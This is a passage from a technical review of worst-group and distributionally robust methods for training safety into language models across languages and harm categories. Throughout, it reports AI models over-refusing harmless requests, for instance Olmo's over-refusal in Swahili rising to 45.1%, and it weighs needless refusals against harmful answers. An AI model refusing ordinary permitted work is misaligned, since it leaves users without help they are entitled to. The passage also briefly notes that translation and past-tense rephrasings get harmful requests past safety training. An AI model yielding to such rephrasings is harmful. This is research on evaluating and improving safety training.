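Average harmful compliance fell by more than 85% in all three models, a larger improvement than any worst-group method has produced on refusals. But over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) rose in each model's worst language, even for Apertus, whose average over-refusal fell. Olmo's over-refusal in Swahili rose from 0.3% to 45.1%, and its harmful compliance in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. In Yoruba, Apertus's harmful compliance fell from 26.7% to 1.2%, but its over-refusal rose from 0% to 27.3%.

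All three languages were in the training data, and the method produces almost the same number of templates in each, so a shortage of templates doesn't explain these failures. The worst groups also differ between models, so no single set of fixed weights would suit them all. Group DRO is promising here because varied examples are already available for every language and label. Nobody has yet tried it on these data, and it would help only if the failing groups also had high losses.

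Whether more weight can help also depends on why the model fails. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (June 2026), Aziz, Hanif and Koto studied three models that refused far fewer harmful requests in rare languages than in common ones. They calculated a "harmfulness direction" in the models' internal states, as Oppong and colleagues did, but used ten common languages instead of English alone. In six rare languages, a prompt's position along this direction still separated harmful from harmless requests well in most cases, even where the model seldom refused. But harmful prompts in those languages scored lower on average than those in common languages, so fewer reached the range in which the model refuses.

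Aziz and colleagues corrected for this without retraining the models. They fitted a small classifier to the models' internal states, using data from the common languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. As the model answered, they added the harmfulness direction if the classifier labelled the prompt harmful and removed it otherwise. The average refusal rate in the six languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests and from 9.8% to 12.7% for harmless ones.

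This seems to conflict with Oppong and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that rare languages retain less than a tenth of the English direction. Both results can be true, because a small difference can still separate two sets of prompts if the prompts in each set vary little along that direction. The negative values they found are harder to reconcile, because these would reverse the order of harmful and harmless prompts. The two studies used different layers and source languages.

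If the model already separates harmful from harmless requests in a language, giving extra weight to a few dozen examples might be enough to connect that distinction to refusal. If it doesn't, the model needs more text in the language, and extra weight on refusals will mostly teach it to refuse requests in that language, whether or not they are harmful. This is an inference, because Aziz and colleagues changed the models' internal states, not their training. A developer could first test whether a simple classifier on the model's internal states can separate the two kinds of request.

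A model may fail to refuse a harmful request even when it internally classifies the request as harmful. After the intervention, the classifier had correctly labelled 67.8% of the harmful requests that Qwen still failed to refuse. For Gemma the figure was 6.3%, so almost all of its remaining failures were classification errors.

### Groups outside the training set

Group DRO's guarantee covers only mixtures of the groups it trained on. The objective doesn't include the loss on any other language. If the training groups are English and French, two models could both have a loss of 0.3 on those languages, while one has a loss of 0.4 on Hausa and the other 4.0. The objective would have the same value for both. Gourabathina and colleagues' proof about omitted groups shows that group DRO could even produce a model that does worse on Hausa than one trained on average loss.

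In practice, improvements often carry over to a new group that has enough in common with the old ones. Oren and colleagues trained on news and on reviews of restaurants and businesses, and their method lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews from another website. Neuwinger and colleagues tested 16 languages that were absent from their safety data. Llama's rate of harmful compliance fell from 16.0% to 2.1%, almost the same as in the languages it had trained on. Apertus's rate fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, compared with 10.2% to 1.1% in the training languages. These gains came from broad data, and the models had probably met many of the languages in their original training.

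*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) describes the same limit in adversarial training, another kind of worst-case training. Adversarial training searches for small changes to each training prompt that would make the model comply, and trains the model to refuse the changed prompts too. Models trained this way can resist elaborate attacks yet comply when someone translates a harmful request or puts it in the past tense. Hu and colleagues argue that the search works well but starts from prompts that cover too little of the language people use.

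To widen the coverage, they start from harmful responses and generate prompts that would lead to them, using a diffusion language model, which can fill in the missing part of a text. They keep the 16 most effective of 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour and use them for adversarial training. They also prove that the expected loss on real prompts differs from the loss on generated ones by at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the highest possible loss and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the generator is from the real distribution. With $M = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two could differ by as much as 2, which is more than most of the losses in the examples above. The method extends protection to new prompts only to the extent that the generated prompts resemble the ones people will write.

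A developer can at least measure performance on groups left out of training, by holding out whole languages, disguises and harm categories and keeping all versions of a request on the same side of the split. Neuwinger and colleagues kept versions together so that the model couldn't train on a translation of a test prompt. Results need to be reported separately for each held-out group, because an average can hide a group on which the model does badly. On 15 kinds of attack that Wu and colleagues left out of training, their consistency method cut the average success rate against Qwen from 48.3% to 16.8%, but one kind still succeeded 54.0% of the time.

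## Worst-group training from preferences and rewards

Preference training gives a model two responses to each prompt and a label for the better one, instead of a single reference answer. The better response is usually the refusal if the request is harmful and the helpful answer if it is harmless.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use such pairs to train a reward model, which scores responses. The language model, called the policy, then writes its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely while keeping the policy close to a reference model, usually an earlier version of the policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs.

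### Where the maximum can enter

A reward model's loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the better response, $y_l$ the worse one, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. DPO replaces the scores with changes in the policy's own probabilities:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

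If $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of a refusal by 2 and lowered that of a harmful answer by 3, the loss is 0.47.

A developer can minimise the highest group average of either loss, or train the policy to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest. These objectives can prioritise different groups. Before DPO starts, the policy is identical to the reference model, so the loss is 0.69 on every pair. A group in which the model already refuses 99% of harmful requests therefore starts with the same loss as one in which it refuses 10%. Group DRO would then give more weight to the group whose comparisons the model learns most slowly, which may not be the group where it is least safe.

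### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, put the maximum in the DPO loss:

$$\min_\pi \max_g L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi; D_g)$$

The algorithm follows the group DRO loop described earlier, except that it draws pairs from the pooled data instead of equally from every group. Because this draws small groups less often, the algorithm multiplies both the loss in the weight update and the change to the policy by $N/N_g$, the total number of pairs divided by the number in that group. For a group with 5% of the data, this factor is 20.

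The method's initials, GRPO, also stand for Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated and now standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In that algorithm, a "group" is a set of responses to the same prompt.

In simulations with two groups and 300 preference pairs, the benefit of Ramesh and colleagues' adaptive group weights depended on why one group did worse. When the groups differed only in size, the adaptive weights did only slightly better than fixed weights in inverse proportion to size. When the groups were equal in size but one was harder to learn, the fixed weights had no effect and the adaptive ones helped. A variant of the method with a squared loss overfitted in some simulations and chose worse responses than ordinary training did.

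Ramesh and colleagues also used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, to prefer each country's most common answer to a randomly chosen alternative. Over five runs, the squared-loss variant gave the worst-off country lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary training on the same loss. Most of the extra weight went to groups 2 and 5. If the groups are numbered in the order the countries are listed, these are Egypt and Japan, which had more data than India or China. A shortage of examples would then not explain their poor results, and weighting by inverse size would have given Japan the least weight.

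### Different opinions or one right answer

People in these countries disagree about the right answer, and one model can satisfy them all only because every prompt names the country. Suppose the prompts left it out, and 80% of the data preferred one answer and 20% the other. With ordinary training, the model would favour the majority's answer with 80% probability, and its loss would be 0.22 on the majority and 1.61 on the minority. Worst-group training would lower that probability to 50%, which would reduce the minority's loss to 0.69 only by raising the majority's to the same level.

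Most safety groups don't conflict in this way. Speakers of Hausa and English largely agree that a model should refuse to help build a bomb and should explain how to kill a frozen computer process. One policy could do well on both languages, so the group with the highest loss is the one where training is unfinished. Groups still disagree over matters such as blasphemy or drugs that are legal in only some countries, and the survey experiment is a closer model for these cases.

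Putting the group's name in the prompt is also only partly suited to safety training. The model can already see what language a prompt is in, but a label placing the request in the harmful group would reveal the judgement the model is supposed to make. Ramesh and colleagues suggest helpful and harmful topics as possible groups, but they did not test their method on safety.

### One reward model for each group

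Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the worst-group idea to the policy's reward:

$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\left[r_u(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Each group $u$ has its own reward model $r_u$, and each training step raises the reward of the group whose reward is currently lowest. The method doesn't need group labels, but the data must show which comparisons came from the same person. It repeatedly assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, then retrains each model on the comparisons from the people assigned to it.

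A single reward model can predict a minority group's preferences poorly. When two groups with different preferences supplied equal amounts of data, a shared model predicted the second group's choices with 70.4% accuracy. Accuracy on the second group fell to 48.8% when the first group was twice as large, and to 42.0% when it was ten times as large, which means the model usually scored the response the minority disliked higher than the one they liked.

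Chakraborty and colleagues then trained a model with 7 billion parameters for three pairs of groups, with GPT-4 simulating the users. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, in per cent, for the two groups in each pair:

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5 and 60.0 | 56.0 and 52.0 | 55.1 and 45.1 |
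| P2 | 54.5 and 56.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 54.0 and 46.0 |
| P3 | 57.8 and 55.6 | 55.9 and 52.6 | 56.0 and 45.0 |

The MaxMin model appears to have learned from equal groups, so the middle column is the fairest comparison. Compared with that column, the gains range from 0.8 to 8.0 points, and the smaller gains could be due to chance because there were only 50 test prompts. These tests concern preferences about ordinary answers, not safety.

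Separate reward models also make it hard to tell which group is least satisfied. A reward model's loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to all of its scores changes none of its predictions, but could stop its group from ever having the lowest reward. Before comparing groups, a developer would have to put the scores on a common scale, for example by measuring each group's improvement over the reference model.

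### Guarding against shifts without naming groups

In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) minimise the DPO loss under the worst distribution within a set distance of the training data, without using groups. One version measures that distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and weights each pair in proportion to $\exp(\ell_i/\tau)$. The other uses Wasserstein distance, which they approximate by penalising losses that change sharply when the data change slightly.

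$\tau$ determines how strongly the KL version favours difficult pairs. At $\tau = 0.1$, a pair whose loss is 0.3 higher gets 20 times the weight. At $\tau = 0.005$, which Xu and colleagues used for some larger models, a pair whose loss is only 0.1 higher gets nearly 500 million times the weight. Mislabelled pairs with high losses could then dominate training, as they can with other methods that reweight individual examples.

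The first test used a small model trained mainly on a preference for text expressing fear and evaluated on preferences that shifted towards anger. Ordinary DPO got much worse as the preference shifted, while both robust versions stayed stable. The robust versions also scored higher on five measures of answer quality, three of which were not used in training. On general benchmarks with Llama-3.1-8B, the KL version raised the instruction-following score from 0.62 to 0.75 and the mathematics score from 0.03 to 0.22, but lowered one reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36. None of these main tests was a safety benchmark.

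Their guarantee is also weaker than ordinary DPO's. Halving the bound on the error in the policy's parameters takes 16 times as much data, compared with about four times for ordinary DPO.

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, argue that making preference training robust to uncertain data is not enough, because small changes to a model's parameters can also undo its safety training. They found that fewer than 0.5% of neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in loss, and they protect the model against changes to those neurons. Vulnerability-Aware Alignment uses parameter changes for a similar purpose. Yang and colleagues' method improved safety on new benchmarks and with noisy labels, and combining it with robustness to uncertain data helped further. It was not designed to improve the worst group.

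### Reinforcement learning on the hardest groups

Reinforcement learning for safety can leave a model much more resistant to attack on some kinds of request than on others. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared a Qwen model before and after such training. Resistance rose most for harassment and misinformation, and little or not at all in some other categories, probably because the training data covered the categories unevenly.

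Group DRO has worked in reinforcement learning for reasoning. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) groups problems by how often the model currently solves them in eight attempts. The groups change as the model improves and need no manual labelling. One method gives more weight to groups with a high average loss. The other leaves the weights unchanged but gives the model more attempts at problems where its results vary most, while keeping the average at four attempts per problem.

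They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on mathematics. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each model solved at least once in eight attempts:

| Model size | Ordinary training | More weight on hard groups | More attempts where results vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

In a separate test, worst-group accuracy on a single attempt was 33.9% with ordinary training, 37.7% with a simpler form of group DRO, and 39.6% with Panaganti and colleagues' weighting method. They did not test safety, and nobody appears to have run this kind of training with languages or harm categories as the groups.

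Extra weight may do little where a safety model fails almost every time. The reinforcement learning algorithm in these experiments, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each response's reward $r$ with the average $\mu$ for the same prompt:

$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{s + \varepsilon}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of those rewards and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Training makes responses with a positive $A$ more likely. If all the responses get the same reward, $A$ is zero for each of them, whatever the group weight.

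Suppose a model refuses harmful requests in some language only 2% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. With four attempts per prompt, about 92% of prompts would produce no refusals, so the model would learn nothing about refusing from them. Sixteen attempts would reduce this to 72%. Increasing the weight on prompts with no refusals would not help, but sampling more attempts would. Starting with supervised examples of refusals in that language would probably be quicker.

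### Limiting the worst costs

An earlier method, Safe RLHF, trains one model to predict a helpfulness score and another to predict a harm score, called the cost. It maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit. An average can hide rare but severe harm, because 100 responses with a cost of 1 have the same average as 99 harmless responses with a cost of 0 and one with a cost of 100.

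Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, instead compare the whole range of costs with that of a reference model:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\left(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\theta(q)\right)_+ dq \ge \kappa$$

$Q_\theta(0.95)$ is the cost that 95% of the policy's responses do not exceed. The developer chooses the weights $w(q)$, which can be equal across the whole range or, as in CVaR, limited to the most harmful responses.

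In a safety test of this method on a 3-billion-parameter model, the cost model classified 55% of responses as safe after supervised fine-tuning alone, 93% with Safe RLHF and 97% with the CVaR weights. Equal weights gave 92%, so the gain came from giving more weight to the worst responses. Compared with Safe RLHF, the CVaR version had lower costs on the worst responses but a higher average cost and lower helpfulness scores.

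The cost model that judged these responses had also guided the training. In a test on new harmful prompts, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's for 28.6% of prompts, more harmful for 24.9%, and about the same for the rest. These figures varied by 7 or 8 points between runs, so the difference is not convincing. A version that put gradually more weight on higher costs did better, with responses judged less harmful for 30.4% of prompts and more harmful for 20.7%. The main tests did not measure over-refusal.

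As with CVaR for classifiers, limiting the worst costs may protect an unlabelled group, but only if the cost model detects harm in that group.

### When the reward model fails the worst group

Every method that relies on a learned reward or cost is likely to have the least accurate reward or cost model for the groups the language model serves worst. These groups often have little data, and the reward model is trained on similar data. For example, as described earlier, reward models agree less often with human preferences on texts in African American English.

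Suppose a reward model prefers the safer response in 95 of 100 English pairs but only 60 of 100 Hausa pairs, and each pair changes the policy by the same amount. In Hausa, 60 changes improve the policy and 40 make it worse, for a net gain of 20, compared with 90 in English. Giving the Hausa pairs ten times the weight multiplies the harmful changes as well as the helpful ones. If accuracy were 42%, as it was for the smallest minority in Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment, most changes would be harmful and extra weight would make the policy worse.

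Reward model errors also affect how much weight each group gets. If the reward model gives low scores to correct refusals in Hausa, Hausa will keep looking like the worst group however well the policy behaves, and training will keep pushing the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly. If it gives high scores to harmful answers because it can't recognise harm in Hausa, the group will seem to be doing well and get little weight.

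Developers can check the reward model's accuracy in each group before training. Having native speakers compare 200 pairs of responses per group is enough to distinguish 60% accuracy from chance. Where accuracy is close to 50%, developers should improve the preference data before giving the group more weight. Capping the group weights would limit the damage from errors that the check misses.

### Using a stronger language as the target

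DPO has no separate reward model, but bad preference pairs cause similar problems. In *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) machine-translated 100 English safety pairs into six languages and trained several models on them. With Llama-3.1-8B, DPO more than halved the average success rate of harmful prompts but hardly changed the rate in Swahili.

Their own method, multilingual reward-gap optimisation, uses the model's behaviour in English as a target. The reward gap is the difference in average log-probability per token between the safe and the unsafe response:

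$$\text{RG} = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l \mid x)$$

For Llama, the gap (RG) was 1.58 in English, 0.60 in Arabic and 0.05 in Swahili, and harmful prompts succeeded 9%, 15% and 57% of the time, respectively. Training minimises $(\beta\,\text{RG}_{\text{target}} - \text{RG}_{\text{English}})^2$ for each translated pair, with the English gap fixed at its original value. A second term keeps the model's internal states for English prompts close to what they were before training.

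The squared difference has an effect similar to that of group DRO, since training pushes a language harder the further it is behind English. With $\beta = 1$, the push would be about 1.6 times as strong for Swahili as for Arabic. This is still not group DRO, because it has no maximum or group weights.

The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded against Llama. The averages also include Chinese and Arabic. ORPO, another preference method, came second on average.

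| Training | English | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.6 | 52.4 | 49.5 | 37.8 | 31.9 |
| DPO | 6.4 | 15.9 | 22.9 | 37.1 | 14.7 |
| ORPO | 9.5 | 15.2 | 18.7 | 21.3 | 11.5 |
| Reward-gap optimisation | 2.2 | 4.8 | 12.4 | 10.8 | 6.0 |

The rate in the worst language fell from 52.4% to 12.4%, while scores on general tasks barely changed. The drop was smaller for Gemma-2, from 20.3% to 16.5% in Bengali, its worst language.

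The method depends on a reliable target. When Zhao and colleagues used the reward gap in Swahili instead of English as the target, the average attack success rate rose to 44.5%, worse than before training. With Bengali, it rose to 58.2%. These results support the concern about reward models, because a weak group's own signal can be too poor to train on.

Newer methods also transfer safety from stronger languages. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) trains the internal pathways that languages share for safety. It reports that rates fell from 49.5% to 10.8% in one weak language and from 37.8% to 5.7% in another. The starting rates match those of Bengali and Swahili in the table. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that existing methods often favoured languages that were in the training data or had plenty of text, and left Swahili and Javanese poorly protected. Its own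 method gave more even results across ten languages, although only four were in its training data.

Using the model's English behaviour as the training target assumes that the model handles English well and that the same standard suits everyone. Oppong and colleagues found that prompts rewritten for local cultures were as weakly connected to the model's English representation of harm as literal translations, and they call for tests that go beyond translated benchmarks. A model trained to copy its English behaviour could miss a local threat that it also doesn't recognise in English.

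Like the tests of Vulnerability-Aware Alignment, Zhao and colleagues' safety tests contain only harmful prompts, so they don't show whether over-refusal rose.

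## What worst-group training costs on average

Training for the worst group often makes a model somewhat worse on the other groups. Suppose a developer uses group DRO to retrain the model from the first section's example of 10,000 requests. Accuracy on the large group of 9,000 requests falls from 97% to 94%, and accuracy on the small group of 1,000 rises from 70% to 85%. Average accuracy drops from 94.3% to 93.1%, because the new model makes 270 more errors in the large group and only 150 fewer in the small one.

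The effect on the average depends on the mixture of requests. The small group gains five times as many percentage points as the large group loses, so the average would stay the same if the small group made up a sixth of requests and would rise if its share were larger.

### Needless refusals and harmful answers

Comparing 270 errors with 150 treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose the developer considers one harmful answer as bad as ten needless refusals. The table shows how the total cost changes, counted in needless refusals:

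| 270 extra errors, large group | 150 avoided errors, small group | Change in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Needless refusals | Needless refusals | +120 |
| Needless refusals | Harmful answers | −1,230 |
| Harmful answers | Needless refusals | +2,550 |
| Harmful answers | Harmful answers | +1,200 |

If the new model adds needless refusals and removes harmful answers, the developer should prefer it whenever a harmful answer is more than 1.8 times as bad as a needless refusal (270 divided by 150). The developer doesn't need to know exactly how much worse it is. If the new model instead adds harmful answers and removes needless refusals, it is better only if a needless refusal is more than 1.8 times as bad as a harmful answer. That is unlikely for requests about explosives, but it could be true of a refusal to explain how to treat an overdose.

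### Why other groups lose accuracy

Statisticians often divide a model's error into bias, variance and noise, and *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) applies this division to gaps between groups. Bias comes from a model that is too limited to fit the data, variance from training on a finite sample, and noise from randomness that no model could predict. Any of the three can cause extra weight on one group to increase error on the others.

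Distributionally robust optimisation can lower average accuracy when a model is too limited to fit every group. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* gives the example of a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a straight line, when the majority and the minority need different lines. Average training gets 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority right, while distributionally robust optimisation gets 83% and 82%. The paper reports that average accuracy rises from 77.5% to 82.5%, but that average counts the two groups equally. If the majority made up 90% of the population, average accuracy would fall from 93.1% to 82.9%. A more flexible model might fit both groups with a curved boundary. Retraining only a guard model's linear last layer is therefore more likely to lead to this conflict than retraining the whole network.

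**Overfitting.** Extra weight on a few examples also makes training more sensitive to their peculiarities. A common rule of thumb for the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \left(\sum_{g} \frac{q_g^2}{n_g}\right)^{-1}$$

where $q_g$ is the weight of group $g$ and $n_g$ its number of examples. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training requests come from a small group. If the two groups have equal weight, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is only about 396. If most of the small group's harmless requests happen to be short, the model may learn to treat short requests as harmless, and it will then make more mistakes in the large group too. The regularisation described earlier can reduce this problem, as can more examples.

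If annotators label 60% of a set of dual-use requests harmful and 40% harmless, and nothing in the text predicts which label a request got, no model can be expected to match more than 60% of those labels. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* proves that when groups differ in this kind of label noise, a model can have equal expected error across them only if it gets extra information or has more bias or variance than the best possible classifier. Without extra information, a developer who insists on equal error rates therefore has to accept worse predictions than the best achievable for at least one group.

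Worst-group training should barely reduce average performance when one model can handle every group well, each group has enough varied examples, and the labels are reliable. Sagawa and colleagues found that the drop can be small in practice, at 1 to 3 points with early stopping. Average performance can also stay nearly the same because the network fits all its training data, but then the worst group may not improve either.

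### How a hard group dominates the objective

The disputed dual-use requests can affect training well beyond their own group. A model that gives each of them a 60% probability of being harmful has a loss of 0.67, the lowest achievable. Suppose the other group consists of harmless requests in Swahili, on which a loss of 0.10 is achievable, and the developer has two models to choose from:

| Model | Loss, disputed requests | Loss, Swahili requests | Worst loss | Largest excess over the achievable loss |
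|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Group DRO selects model B, even though this raises the Swahili loss by 0.48 and lowers the loss on the disputed requests by only 0.02. Even if the disputed loss were at its minimum of 0.67, reducing a Swahili loss of 0.60 would not improve the objective.

The weights make this worse during training. If the losses stay at 0.67 and 0.50 and the step size for the weights is 0.5, the disputed requests have about 99% of the weight after 50 updates from equal weights. Training on the Swahili requests almost stops, although only their loss could still fall substantially.

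### Measuring each group against its own best

One remedy, which Oren and colleagues used in an approximate form for topics, is to subtract from each group's loss the lowest loss that the same kind of model could achieve on it:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \left\{ L_g(\theta) - L_g^{*} \right\}, \qquad L_g^{*} = \min_{\theta'} L_g(\theta')$$

Agarwal and Zhang (2022) call the difference regret in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. Under their objective, minimax regret, model A would be the best choice in the table above.

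Agarwal and Zhang illustrate the difference with a model that guesses a number, where the loss is the squared error. In one distribution the number is always 0.1, and in the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model can guess either 0.3 or 0.6. Ordinary distributionally robust optimisation chooses 0.6, because its worst loss is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. But most of that loss is unavoidable noise in the second distribution. Guessing 0.6 has a regret of 0.21 on the first distribution, while the largest regret from guessing 0.3 is only 0.03.

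Minimax regret can also select a poor model. In another of their examples, slightly simplified here, the lowest achievable losses on two groups are 0 and 0.40, but no single model achieves both. One model has losses of 0.50 and 0.90, and another has losses of 0.51 and 0.40. Minimax regret selects the first because its largest regret is 0.50 rather than 0.51. Most developers would prefer the second, which is almost as good on one group and much better on the other, and ordinary group DRO would select it.

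The lowest achievable loss is also hard to measure. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) notes that researchers usually can't estimate noise directly, because they don't have the best possible classifier to compare with. A developer can try to estimate the lowest loss by training a separate model on each group, but a high loss may then reflect a shortage of data rather than noise, as in the earlier example of the rare language.

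In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) guard against this when predicting disease from medical records. They estimate each group's achievable loss from patients held out of training, then subtract a margin that is larger when the estimate is less certain. For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, the margin lowered the estimate from 0.237 to 0.027, so nearly all of that hospital's loss counted as avoidable during training, much as it would in ordinary group DRO.

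Konti and colleagues' method also encourages information sharing between groups, so their results don't isolate the effect of minimax regret. In a test on US health survey data where each group had different measurements, the method's largest excess loss was 0.278, lower than the 0.299 to 0.373 for other methods. In a similar test on four small hospitals, it was 0.219, higher than the 0.178 to 0.201 for other methods. They think unreliable estimates for the smallest hospitals partly explain the worse result.

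Even with perfect estimates, minimax regret only ensures that a group's performance is close to the best this kind of model can achieve for it, which may still be poor. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* therefore advises developers to check first whether the separately trained models perform acceptably. If those models don't, the developer needs better data or a better model.

The same paper proves that any model that locally minimises the average loss on a fixed mixture of groups also locally solves the robust problem for some choice of values subtracted from the group losses. A developer could therefore justify many different trade-offs by adjusting those values. Developers should publish the values they use.

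### Ignoring suspected outliers

Subtracting a group's achievable loss doesn't tell the developer which examples have wrong labels. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, address this for methods without group labels, such as CVaR, by dropping the examples with the highest losses at each step. If $\ell_{(1)} \ge \dots \ge \ell_{(n)}$ are the losses in a batch and $\epsilon$ is the share to ignore, the CVaR version minimises

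$$\min_{\eta} \left\{ \frac{1}{\alpha\,(n - k)} \sum_{j=k+1}^{n} \left(\ell_{(j)} - \eta\right)_+ + \eta \right\}, \qquad k = \lfloor \epsilon n \rfloor$$

In the earlier example of 10,000 comments, CVaR with $\alpha$ at 5% trained only on the 500 mislabelled ones. With $\epsilon$ also at 5%, DORO would discard those and train on the 500 comments from the neglected group. But if the developer set $\epsilon$ to 10%, DORO would discard the neglected group as well.

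Zhai and colleagues tested the diagnosis on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. CVaR and chi-square DRO were less accurate than average training and fluctuated during training. Both became stable after the researchers removed the 1,000 of 5,049 training examples that average-trained models fitted worst. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels hardly affected average training but made both robust methods much worse.

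On CivilComments, DORO raised CVaR's average accuracy from 89.1% to 90.5% and its worst-group accuracy from 63.9% to 68.0%, although the confidence intervals overlap. On the celebrity photographs, DORO barely changed the worst-group accuracy of chi-square DRO and lowered its average accuracy from 83.9% to 82.2%. Worst-group accuracy there peaked when $\epsilon$ was 0.5%, and a much larger $\epsilon$ lowered both worst-group and average accuracy. The smallest group is less than 1% of those data, so even a modest $\epsilon$ could discard much of it. Zhai and colleagues left a version for group DRO to future work. With group labels, a developer could discard high-loss examples within each group, so that a small group would not lose more than its share.

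Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, separate errors in the training data from changes in the data after training. They assume that an adversary has replaced a share $\epsilon$ of the training examples, and that the clean distribution $P_0$ may then shift by a Wasserstein distance of up to $\rho$:

$$\min_{w} \max_{Q:\, W_1(P_0, Q) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\ell(w; x, y)\right]$$

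Their algorithm must solve this using only the contaminated data. Instead of deleting high-loss examples, it uses robust estimates of averages, which a few extreme examples can't move far. The error in the worst-case loss is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so halving the bound requires reducing the contamination to a quarter of its original level.

The guarantee covers linear models with certain convex losses, so it might apply to the last layer of a guard model but not to a whole language model. It doesn't cover group DRO either, because if a group makes up less than $\epsilon$ of the data, the adversary could replace every example in it, and no algorithm could then recover the information needed to fit that group.

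### Limiting the group weights

A developer who can't tell noise from neglect can limit how much weight any group receives. Khan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning*, add a penalty for moving away from equal weights $u$:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{q \in \Delta_m} \left\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta) - \lambda D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, u) \right\}$$

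For fixed losses, the maximum is at weights proportional to $\exp(L_g/\lambda)$. The three groups used earlier to explain the training loop, with losses of 0.2, 1.0 and 0.6, would get these weights:

| $\lambda$ | Harmful, English | Harmful, rare language | Harmless but sounds harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

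The penalty weakens the guarantee for the worst group, because the penalised objective can understate the highest group loss by up to $\lambda \log m$. With $m = 20$ groups and $\lambda = 0.1$, that is 0.30. A group that is doing badly for fixable reasons may also need more weight than the penalty allows.

Khan and colleagues tested the penalty on speech recognition in five languages. Their groups were four randomly generated sets of training targets for the same recordings, not groups of speakers. At the training step they examined, one set received all the weight without the penalty, while the weights stayed between 0.23 and 0.28 with it. The average word error rate was 8.9% with equal weights. Moderate reweighting, with $\lambda = 1$, lowered it to 8.4%, while reweighting without the penalty raised it slightly to 9.1%.

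### Reporting the trade-off

Comparing results only before and after worst-group training can miss a better compromise. In the example of 10,000 requests, suppose a model with limited weights reached 80% on the small group and 94.0% on average. It would achieve two thirds of the small group's gain with a quarter of the loss in average accuracy. Developers should therefore train models at several settings and plot average accuracy against worst-group accuracy, leaving out any model that another beats on both.

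*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) notes that tuning a group DRO setting by worst-group validation loss already requires training a separate model for each candidate value. A developer can use those models to plot the curve with little extra computation, but the final figures should come from test data not used for tuning.

The curve doesn't distinguish harmful answers from needless refusals, so the developer should also report both error rates for every group, with the number of test items behind each. Precision, the share of refused requests that are harmful, is also useful. Suppose the 9,000 requests in the example are all harmless and the 1,000 are all harmful. The original model refuses 700 harmful requests and 270 harmless ones, a precision of 72%. The new model refuses 850 harmful requests and 540 harmless ones, a precision of 61%. Yang and colleagues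 similarly found that models in their benchmark with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision.

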